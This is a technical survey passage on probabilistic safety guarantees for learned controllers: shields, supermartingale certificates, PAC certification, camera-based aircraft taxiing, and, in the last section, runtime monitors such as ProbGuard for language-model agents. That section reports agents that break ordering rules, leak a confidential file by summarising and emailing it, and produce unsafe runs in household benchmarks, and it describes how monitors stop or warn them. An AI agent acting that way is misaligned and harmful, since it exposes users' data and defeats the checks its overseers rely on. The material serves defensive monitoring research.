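In tests by Ascari and colleagues, violations fell by 75% for the agent that started without data and by 98% for the one with a pretrained estimator. The first agent therefore committed roughly twelve times as many violations as the second, which gives an idea of how much earlier data help.

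### When the environment changes

All these guarantees apply only to the environment that produced the data, and Brorholt and colleagues state that they assume a static one. If a change in the weather raises a drone's crash probability from 5% to 10%, the new probability lies outside every interval in the table above that permits the action. The shield will keep accepting the action, and nothing in its calculation will show that the guarantee no longer holds.

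Robust shielding tolerates some change in the environment because the adversary in a robust MDP may pick a different distribution at every step. The guarantee therefore still holds if the probabilities vary over time but stay within their intervals. This tolerance shrinks as data accumulate. In the worked example, a shield built from 1,000 samples would remain valid if the crash probability rose to 8%, but a rise to 6% would invalidate one built from 100,000 samples. Designers who expect conditions to vary should therefore keep the intervals wider than sampling error requires, although this makes the shield stricter.

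If the distribution over next states shifts by at most η′ in total variation distance for every state and action, a fixed policy's failure probability over H steps rises by at most H · η′, so small shifts can matter more in longer runs. Over the quadrotor's 600 steps, a shift of 0.001 could raise the failure probability by as much as 0.6.

Mixing data from different conditions causes a similar problem. Suppose an action crashes with probability 2% on calm days and 8% on windy days, and half of the 100,000 samples come from each kind of day. The confidence interval will be centred on 5% with an upper limit of about 5.3%, so the shield will underestimate the risk on windy days. Adding the wind to the state would solve this, but there would be more states to sample.

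The adaptive shield pools all its counts from the start of training, so continuing to learn during operation corrects outdated estimates only slowly. After 10,000 samples with 500 crashes, another 1,000 samples at the new crash rate of 10% would raise the estimate only from 5% to about 5.5%. Discarding the old samples would correct the estimate sooner, but the intervals would widen again and the shield would block actions it had previously allowed. Brorholt and colleagues cite other shields that adapt to a changing environment, but those require access to the equations that govern it.

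## Certifying the learned controller without a safety layer

Safety layers often replace commands that would have done no harm. On one axis of the real quadrotor, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's inputs. Heck and colleagues proved that a safe shield must override some controllers that were already safe enough. If engineers can prove that the trained controller itself meets the required probability, they don't need a supervisor or a fallback.

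Such a proof also avoids the impossibility theorem for shields, because it can cover what the controller would do in every branch. In the five-state model with a failure threshold of 0.5, this kind of certification would accept *left only* and *right only* and reject *both*.

### The certificate condition

The proof usually takes the form of a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets four conditions:

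- B(x) is at least 0 in every state.
- B(x) is at most β in every starting state.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x).

The probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most β. As with shields, x includes the monitor automaton's state if the rule depends on history. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ville's inequality, a result about supermartingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value never exceeds the current value. Researchers therefore call B a supermartingale certificate, or a barrier certificate.

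To prove the bound, we stop each run when it first reaches an unsafe state and keep B at its value from then on. B starts at β or less and no step raises its expected value, so its expected value after n steps is at most β. Let q be the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state within n steps. B is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least q. Hence q ≤ β for every n, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most β.

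If the expected value of B may rise by up to c at each step, it is at most β + cH after H steps. The same argument bounds the probability of failure within H steps by β + cH. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, credit this version to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner. The bound can weaken quickly. For a jet-engine model with known noise, they found a certificate with c ≈ 0.038, which gives no guarantee beyond 26 steps, even for a run that starts at B = 0.

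The exact failure probability from each state meets all four conditions, so it is the tightest possible certificate. Computing it for a continuous system is hard, but any function that meets the conditions gives a valid bound.

### A drone on a line

Suppose a drone must keep its gap to a vehicle below 0.5 m. At each step, the controller halves the gap with probability 0.8, but a gust doubles it with probability 0.2. The gap starts at 0.05 m.

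One candidate is B = gap/0.5, which starts at 0.1. Each step multiplies it on average by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so B does not rise on average and the failure probability is at most 0.1. The square, B = (gap/0.5)², starts at 0.01. Each step multiplies it on average by 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so it does not rise on average either, and the bound improves to 0.01. The exact failure probability is (0.2/0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.004, because the drone fails only if the doublings ever outnumber the halvings by four.

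In this example the disturbance shrinks with the gap, but more often the noise is just as strong when the drone is in the ideal position. Suppose the controller halves the gap at every step, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm then shifts the drone. At a gap of zero, B = (gap/0.5)² rises by 0.0016 per step on average. Over 600 steps this gives a bound of 0.96, which is too high to be useful. The fourth power, B = (gap/0.5)⁴, rises by at most 0.0000092 per step on average, which gives a bound of 0.0055 for a drone that starts at a gap of zero.

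Both calculations use the same drone and controller. The limit is more than 20 standard deviations away, so the true failure probability is far below either bound. A loose bound may therefore mean only that the designer chose a poor certificate.

No certificate can give this drone a useful bound for unlimited time, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a system with additive Gaussian noise eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses finite horizons. If the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ from every safe state, a run of H steps starting from a safe state is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. This is the formula from the first section, but the steps don't have to be independent here, because the 1 − δ bound holds from every safe state.

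### Training a certificate beside the controller

People can seldom guess a suitable B for a neural controller, so Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train it as a second neural network in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, covers the requirement that the system reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. Its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target or the value becomes too high. Because the value is non-negative, it cannot keep falling forever, so one of these must eventually happen. They also scale the function differently, so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − η) in unsafe states. For η = 0.9, the value must therefore grow at least tenfold before a violation.

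Ordinary reinforcement learning first produces a rough controller. A learner then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the certificate conditions at a set of sample states, and a verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If the verifier finds states where a condition fails, it adds them to the learner's samples and refines its grid. The loop ends when the check succeeds or after three hours.

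There are infinitely many states, so the verifier checks the fall in expected value only at grid points and demands an extra margin there. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the expected value must fall by more than τK at each grid point, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

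and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system's dynamics and the controller. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, for example, K is 10, so a grid with τ = 0.001 needs a margin of 0.01. Smoother networks allow a coarser grid, so the training also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

The table gives the highest satisfaction probability that the method certified on three simulated tasks. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units.

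| Task | 100 rounds of pretraining, both networks adjusted | 20 rounds, controller fixed | 20 rounds, both networks adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two variables | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | none | none |
| Navigation past two obstacles | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

Training for safety and for reaching the target at the same time clearly helped. For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues extended an earlier type of certificate, in which safety is considered only after proving that the system reaches the target. This gave guarantees of 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, but none for the obstacle task.

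The other columns are less encouraging for anyone who already has a controller, because the method certified none of the briefly trained controllers when they were held fixed. They may have been unsafe, or the search may have failed. When the method could change the controller, it succeeded on two of the three tasks, so it seems better at producing a controller it can certify than at certifying an existing one. None of the bounds reaches the 0.99 that the quadrotor's designers required.

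The grid also limits the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points and one with five needs 10 billion. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems, with conditions that hold over the entire state space. It outperforms earlier methods but handles at most five variables. A standard quadrotor model has twelve, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates.

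In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid the difficult search for a certificate. Reinforcement learning already estimates a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. They prove that, for suitable rewards and under some conditions on how quickly the system reaches rewarded states, a constant minus this function is a valid certificate. One would then estimate the controller's value function and check the resulting certificate. So far they have tested this on finite grid worlds. The method applies only to controllers that satisfy their specification with probability 1, so it can't establish a bound such as 0.99.

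In *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) also address satisfaction with probability 1. They prove that their certificates exist whenever a continuous-time system meets its requirement, and warn that a system can enter and leave a region between two samples. A certificate for a drone that acts every 0.1 s may therefore miss a brief violation between steps.

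### Certificates computed from samples

The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues needs the noise distribution to bound the expected value of the certificate. Taoran Wu and several co-authors use samples instead and obtain PAC guarantees, though only one of their three methods treats the system as a complete black box.

That method appears in Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. It uses only observed transitions, each consisting of a state and the state that followed. The guarantee contains three separate numbers. Suppose they are a confidence of 99.9%, a share of 99% and a probability of 95%:

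- The confidence refers to the data. If engineers repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, it would accept a false certificate at most once in 1,000 repetitions on average.
- The share refers to states. A correct certificate covers at least 99% of the safe set, measured by volume.
- The probability refers to the next step. From each state in that share, the next state is safe with probability at least 95%.

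Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step of a run. This does not ensure that runs stay safe, because the share measures volume, not how often runs visit each state. Suppose a drone drifts in every run to a narrow strip at the edge of the safe set and always leaves the set from there. If the strip makes up less than 1% of the volume, the certificate can be correct even though every run fails. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the safety of every trajectory, and they consider guarantees over longer horizons generally infeasible for a black box without extra knowledge, such as Lipschitz constants.

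The finite-time method of Wu and colleagues assumes that the designer knows the system's equations but not the noise distribution. It requires the certificate condition to hold for M sampled disturbances instead of all possible ones. If the certificate has m adjustable coefficients and enters the calculation linearly,

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough. With confidence 1 − δ, a run that starts anywhere in the certified set then stays there for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. The confidence covers all states in the set at once, which is what makes a guarantee for several steps possible. If it covered only one state chosen in advance, it would not apply to the random state that the system reaches next.

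In an example with two variables, the certificate was a polynomial with 15 coefficients. Computing it with ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence requires about 4,400 samples. The computation took nearly eight minutes and guaranteed five safe steps with probability 0.951. To guarantee the quadrotor's 600 steps with probability 0.99, ε would have to be about 0.000017, which requires 2.6 million samples, each adding a constraint to the optimisation problem.

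Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, extend the guarantee to unlimited time. They assume the disturbances lie in a known bounded range and every part of that range has positive probability. They prove that a system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no disturbance in the range can make the system leave.

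The method therefore first computes such a set and then uses samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely within K steps. This probability is at least (1 − ε)^K, and the system stays safe forever once it is inside the set. In one example with ε = 0.03, the system reaches the set from a certain starting state in at most two steps, so it is safe forever with probability at least 0.97² = 0.9409. The finite-time bound for the same ε is 0.97^H, which is below 0.05 at H = 100 steps.

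In that example, the invariant set fills only 10% of the safe set. On average over three repetitions, the method certified permanent safety with probability at least 0.8 for 43% of the safe set, and with probability at least 0.5 for 74%. For a system with six variables, the shares were 19% and 73%. These gains depend on the noise having a bounded range. The quadrotor's model has Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so it has no robust invariant set within its limits.

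The published examples of both 2026 methods are polynomial systems. A neural network with the usual activation functions is not a polynomial, so these tools cannot yet certify a system controlled by such a network.

### A robot that must evade to the correct side

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023) start with a controller that already works, verify it by counting runs, and let learning change it only slightly. This avoids any search for a certificate.

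The task is to drive a small wheeled robot past a moving obstacle to a goal. A rule applies whenever the obstacle is ahead and the two would come within 0.4 m of each other during the next second if both kept their speed and direction. The robot must then turn left or right, depending on the obstacle's position and direction, until it is perpendicular to its original path, and continue driving away from that path. Ships must follow similar rules so that other ships can predict their movements. Krasowski and colleagues note that common collision-avoidance methods cannot easily enforce a particular manoeuvre.

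The procedure has three steps:

1. **Verify the baseline with random changes.** At every time step, the software adds a random amount of up to 0.002 m/s to the commanded speed and up to 0.01 rad/s to the turning rate, in either direction. The robot obeyed the rule in all 50 simulated runs.
2. **Learn within the same limits.** A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the changes instead. It receives a reward for getting closer to the goal than the baseline's own command would have done.
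3. **Verify the learned controller.** Krasowski and colleagues run the same test on the final controller.

Fifty runs without a violation give 92.3% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. Each run also gets a score, which is −1 if the robot breaks the rule and otherwise rises with progress towards the goal and time saved. This score measures performance, unlike an ordinary robustness score, which measures the margin of safety.

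| Controller | Satisfaction probability (92.3% confidence) | Lowest score in 50 runs | Average score in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | at least 95% | 0.276 | 0.76 |
| Baseline with random changes | at least 95% | 0.276 | not reported |
| Learned controller | at least 95% | 0.221 | 0.78 |

Learning left the guarantee unchanged, but its benefit is doubtful. The scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.3. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.03, so the measured gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The agent also had little room to improve. A run lasts at most 300 steps of 0.033 s, and over that time a change of 0.002 m/s moves the robot by about 2 cm. By the end of training, the agent mostly chose changes near the limits, which suggests that wider limits might have allowed a larger gain.

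The learned controller must be verified again because the initial test covers only random changes, not deliberate ones. Over 300 steps, random changes to the turning rate mostly cancel out and typically turn the robot by about 0.003 rad, while an agent that always pushes in the same direction turns it by 0.1 rad. It is therefore sensible to look for a safe controller within the limits that passed the initial test, but the guarantee for the learned controller comes only from its own 50 runs.

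Krasowski and colleagues also ran the controllers on physical robots in the Robotarium, a test bed that researchers can use remotely. Only the small network and the baseline had to run during operation, and they ran fast enough without optimising the code. The paper shows example trajectories from these tests but no satisfaction rate.

### Costs compared with a safety layer

A certificate search usually has to handle a larger problem than a shield does. The shield for *PAC-MAN* could leave out the dots in the maze, but a certificate for a player that reacts to the dots has to account for them, because they affect where the player goes next. Counting runs avoids this difficulty, but strict requirements need many more than 50 runs.

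Retraining is a greater problem because a certificate applies only to the network that the verifier checked, whereas a shield's proof covers every controller. Engineers can first try the old certificate on the new network, rechecking only the condition on expected values, since the other conditions don't involve the controller. If that check fails, they have to search for a new certificate. The statistical method requires 50 fresh runs for each new version, and its stated confidence is too high if engineers keep testing versions until one passes.

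A certified controller loses no performance to overrides, but it may lose some during training. The loss function of Žikelić and colleagues contains terms for the certificate conditions and for smoothness, but none for speed or energy use. Krasowski and colleagues protected the guarantee by allowing only tiny changes. Neither group compared its controller with a shielded one on the same task, so their results don't show which approach loses more performance.

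A certified controller that runs alone also lacks a Simplex system's independently tested fallback, which might still recover the system if the model is wrong.

Engineers can combine the two approaches by checking the certificate condition during operation. The system uses a command from a new, unverified network only if that command does not raise the expected value of B. Otherwise, it uses the command from the old, certified controller, which always meets the condition. The proof above therefore covers every new network, so retraining no longer requires a new certificate.

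The drawback is that unnecessary overrides return. In the five-state model, a certificate for *left only* has the value 0.5 at the start, 1 in the left room and 0 in the right room. Used as a safety layer, it leaves *left only* unchanged but blocks the reckless action of *right only*, even though the two controllers are equally safe.

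## An aircraft that taxis by camera

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the software has the machine's exact state, which motion-capture cameras provided for the quadrotor's safety layer. Boeing's experimental system for taxiing aircraft has only an estimate, which a neural network called TaxiNet makes from the images of an onboard camera. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line.

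*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely this aircraft is to stray more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35° away from it. It replaces the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of how often the network is wrong, which makes the calculation very fast. But with this table, the result holds only if the error in each image is independent of earlier errors, given the aircraft's position and heading. Camera errors often persist from one image to the next.

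### From an error table to a Markov chain

The model divides the distance into five classes and the heading into three. "Straight" means within about 11.7° of the centre line, and "left" and "right" cover larger angles, up to 35°. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 test images with known positions and counted its outputs for each true class. The table shows the counts for the heading.

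| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of that report in that true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network makes no blatant errors, such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line. However, it reported a left heading for 211 images of an aircraft that was pointing right.

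To see how a row becomes a transition, suppose the controller turns the aircraft by one class against the reported heading and does nothing if the report is "straight". An aircraft that is pointing right then has three possible next states:

- With probability 0.516 the report is correct, and the aircraft straightens.
- With probability 0.377 the report is "straight", and the aircraft keeps pointing right.
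- With probability 0.107 the report is "left". The controller turns the aircraft further right, past 35°, and it breaks the rule.

In general, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′],

where the sum runs over all reports y. α(s, y) is the entry from the error table, g(y) is the controller's command, and f gives the aircraft's next state. The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

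The result is a Markov chain, so the backward recursion from the first section applies. With this simple steering rule, an aircraft that starts straight has about a 3.3% chance (0.304 × 0.107) of turning too far within two steps and a 10% chance within four. The published model has its own steering rule and also tracks the distance. PRISM evaluates it over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. A larger network would not slow this down, because the table's size depends only on the number of classes.

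Păsăreanu and colleagues consider short horizons sufficient because a separate planner divides the route into segments between waypoints. Risk still accumulates across segments, as it does across steps.

### A guard that rejects suspect images

The study also tests a run-time guard, a set of rules that use the values of individual neurons to predict when the network is about to be wrong. One rule has eight conditions that together predict an error of more than 1 m or 5°. If an image triggers such a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After M rejections in a row, the system stops and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. The guard needs access to the network's neuron values, so it would not work with a black-box controller.

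The guard let through 9,125 of the 11,108 test images, or 82.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuilt the error tables from these images and found lower failure probabilities for both rules. Their graphs for a horizon of four steps show confidence intervals no higher than 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. The guard makes these intervals narrower.

The paper describes the probability of stopping as very small, but it depends heavily on M. The modeled probability is 0.179^M per step. For M = 3, this is 0.57% per step, or 16% over 30 steps, while for M = 5 it is only about 0.6% over 30 steps. The camera also has to take about 22% more images. The model does not count lost progress because it keeps the aircraft's state the same while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling without a new steering command.

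These figures assume that each retaken image is rejected or accepted independently of the one before. But low sun or a dirty lens will still be there a fraction of a second later. If the cause of a rejection always lasted through the retakes, the probability of stopping at a given step would be 17.9% for every M.

### Glare that lasts many images

Persistent errors distort the main calculation even more. Suppose glare makes the network report a left heading, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five such reports in a row. Glare begins about once in 1,000 images and ends with probability 0.1 at each image, so it affects about 1% of all images. The error table records only this 1% rate. If the errors were independent, the probability that five given consecutive images were all wrong would be 0.01⁵, and about one in ten million runs of 1,000 images would fail. But each spell of glare lasts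 at least five images with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so nearly half of all such runs fail.

Collecting more test images would not reveal the problem, because it would only make the estimate of the 1% more precise. The solution is to make glare part of the state, with its own error table and probabilities of starting and ending. Measuring these probabilities requires continuous video, since shuffled images don't show how long glare lasts.

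*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) takes this approach for adaptive cruise control. It models missed detections as a Markov chain, so a miss can persist, and designs a controller around that model. In the paper's driving scenarios, this controller was more robust and performed better than traditional ones. The method assumes that the rates of switching between detecting and missing are known, and the paper acknowledges that they may change with the weather, traffic and light.

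Errors can also be correlated within a single image. To keep their model small, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat errors in distance and heading as independent, although a badly lit image may well cause both. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measured the effect of a similar assumption in a system that uses GPT-4.1 to interpret the scene. The method returns a set of possible states that should contain 90% of the probability. Ignoring the correlation made these sets up to 4.6 times larger than necessary, but they still covered the required probability. This failure is tolerable because a planner that allows for too many states becomes overcautious rather than unsafe.

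### Bright and dark images

The original study assumes that the test images are independent samples from the same fixed distribution that the aircraft will encounter. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network identified the heading class correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network was right in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and reported a left heading in 621.

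Watson and colleagues then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting. The table gives the highest probability of breaking either rule within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
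| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. The published accuracies imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, about 33% of all runs would fail, so the pooled figure is a fair average in this case. But it overstates the risk of a bright run tenfold and greatly understates the risk of a dark one. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would miss the obvious remedy of using the system only in good light.

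Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for lighting that changes unpredictably between blocks of 20 steps. Suppose a block fails with probability at most ε in either kind of light, and the aircraft that survive it again satisfy the condition on starting positions. Then the probability of a failure within k blocks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever the order of the lighting. For TaxiNet, they found a suitable starting condition with ε = 0.306, which bounds the probability of failure within five blocks at 84%. For bright light alone, a stricter starting condition gives ε = 0.01 and lowers the five-block bound to 4.9%.

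This removes the need to predict the order of the conditions, but someone must still name every condition in advance and collect images for it. The analysis still assumes that errors within a block are independent given the aircraft's state, so the bound doesn't cover a few seconds of glare on a bright day. Watson and colleagues advise treating the exact probabilities with caution because the models are coarse.

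### Uncertain error frequencies

An error table comes from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability. Their tool could not analyze more than four steps within two hours, and it left out every error that did not appear in the data. In 2,101 images, the network never reported a right heading for an aircraft pointing left, but the true frequency of this error could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Watson and colleagues' model of a small racing car has a similar weakness. It gives a failure probability of zero on straight track of any length, but its error tables are based on about 1,000 simulated sensor readings per state.

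Interval models, like those behind robust shields, handle longer horizons. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of detection in each. Because detection also varies within a bin, it fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but they contain fewer images, which makes the Clopper–Pearson intervals wider.

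They tested this in a driving simulator with the object detector YOLO11. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the satisfaction rate was 34%. The model that treated observed frequencies as exact predicted a range that excluded the true satisfaction probability at every bin width. The new model's range always included it, although the test on a synthetic detector showed that wide bins make the range very loose.

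The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures the real variation within each bin. The intervals also treat 181,000 images as independent, although they come from only 500 drives. A 5 m bin contains about nine images from each drive. If those nine were nearly identical, the correct interval would be about three times as wide.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether such a model still applies in a new environment. They record runs there and compute, for each state, the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. In two simulated tasks, this check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

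It is less convincing as a guarantee. To get a single figure for the system, Peper and colleagues take the median over all states, so up to half of the states may fit worse than that figure indicates. They describe the lowest value as a conservative alternative, but even that is too high, because the safety proof requires every state to fit. If each of 100 states fits with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of them fit with probability only 0.37.

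### Every lighting condition at every step

Another way to deal with glare is to model the camera without probabilities. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate the image the camera would see, given the machine's state and physical conditions such as the lighting. A verifier then considers every condition within a fixed range and allows the condition to change at every step. A proof of safety therefore covers glare that lasts for one image or a hundred, provided the range includes it and the generated images are realistic.

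On an emergency-braking benchmark with an existing image generator, Akinwande and colleagues' procedure resolved the entire state space, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. With colour images and the new network, it resolved over 80%. These figures include regions where the procedure found a crash, so they don't measure how much of the state space is safe. They also trained a network for aircraft taxiing that reproduced unseen images more faithfully than the earlier generator, but they ran the verification only on the braking task.

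The method gives a yes-or-no answer for each region, so it cannot show that an aircraft is safe with probability 0.99. It may also reject a system because of a sequence that would hardly ever occur, such as light that alternates between bright and dark at every image. Ruling out such sequences requires a model of how conditions change over time, which the error table left out.

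## Language-model agents under temporal rules

A language-model agent calls tools, such as a database query or a program that sends email. A large language model (LLM) generates each call from the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Many rules for these agents concern the order of calls. For example, a shop may require its customer-service agent to authenticate a customer before reading an order. This is written ¬*read* W *authenticated*, where W is the weak until operator. The monitor automaton starts in *unknown customer* and moves to *authenticated* after a successful check. If the agent reads an order first, the automaton moves to the marked state *broken*.

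Checking each of an agent's calls in isolation misses violations that arise only from a sequence of calls. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. No single call is unsafe, but together they leak data. For the same reason, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats duties under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as rules over an agent's whole run.

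LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different sequences of calls. A safety layer can estimate how likely the rest of a run is to break the rule and intervene when the risk is too high. Alternatively, it can check every call against the rule and block those that would break it.

### Learning a Markov chain from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk with a Markov chain learned from the agent's past runs. Its running example is a household robot that may leave the kitchen for at most 10 minutes at a time when the stove is on. The work first appeared in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard*.

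An expert first chooses a few statements that are true or false at each moment. In this case, the statements are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for at least 10 minutes". Each combination of truth values is an abstract state, so three statements give at most eight states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

The software then counts transitions in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 31/184, or 16.8%. A small number of runs will miss some transitions that can occur, so the software adds one imaginary observation of every transition the expert considers possible. If 30 visits to a state all led to the same safe state and three other transitions are possible, each of those three gets a probability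 of 1/34, or about 2.9%.

During operation, the monitor identifies the current abstract state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that a run from there never reaches the unsafe state. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor intervenes.

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention. In "stop" mode, the monitor ends the run. In "reflect" mode, it adds a warning to the LLM's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The LLM then reconsiders its plan, but nothing forces it to follow the warning.

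### Household tasks and simulated driving

In the household experiments, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot on tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues learned the chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Monitor | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
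| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At θ = 0.9, stopping prevented about 38 unsafe runs per 100 but also lost 49 completed tasks. Reflecting prevented 27 unsafe runs and lost only 12 completed tasks, which is a much better trade-off. However, 14% of runs were still unsafe with reflecting, more than the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 might suggest.

The imaginary observations may explain some of the lost tasks. If a robot has to pass through five states like the one above, each with a 2.9% chance of an unsafe transition, its estimated risk is about 14%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would stop it even if no recorded run had failed in those states.

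The driving experiments used Apollo, an automated driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Apollo contains no LLM, and Wang and colleagues included it to show that the monitor works with any kind of controller. Several of the traffic rules have deadlines, such as the rule that the car must stop within 10 seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. A monitor automaton counts down the remaining steps and enters its marked state if the car has not stopped in time.

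The table shows how many seconds before each violation the monitor raised an alarm. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. Its results here are for the strictest of its three settings.

| Rule in each scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
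| No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Stop for red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the long warning is not evidence that it can predict violations. The results at θ = 0.3 are more meaningful because there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds for each calculation, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it only every 0.5 to 1 second, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would be useless in practice.

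These tests measured only the warnings, not how many violations the monitor would have prevented or how often the car would still have reached its destination.

Overhead is a smaller concern for the household robot. A fresh calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but the software can store the result for each abstract state in advance. A lookup then takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 for a model with 32 states, which is negligible compared with the time an LLM takes to respond.

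### What the PAC bound covers

ProbGuard's PAC guarantee is about how accurate the learned chain is. For the values Wang and colleagues analyse, given enough recorded runs, the chain's satisfaction probability is within ε = 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence.

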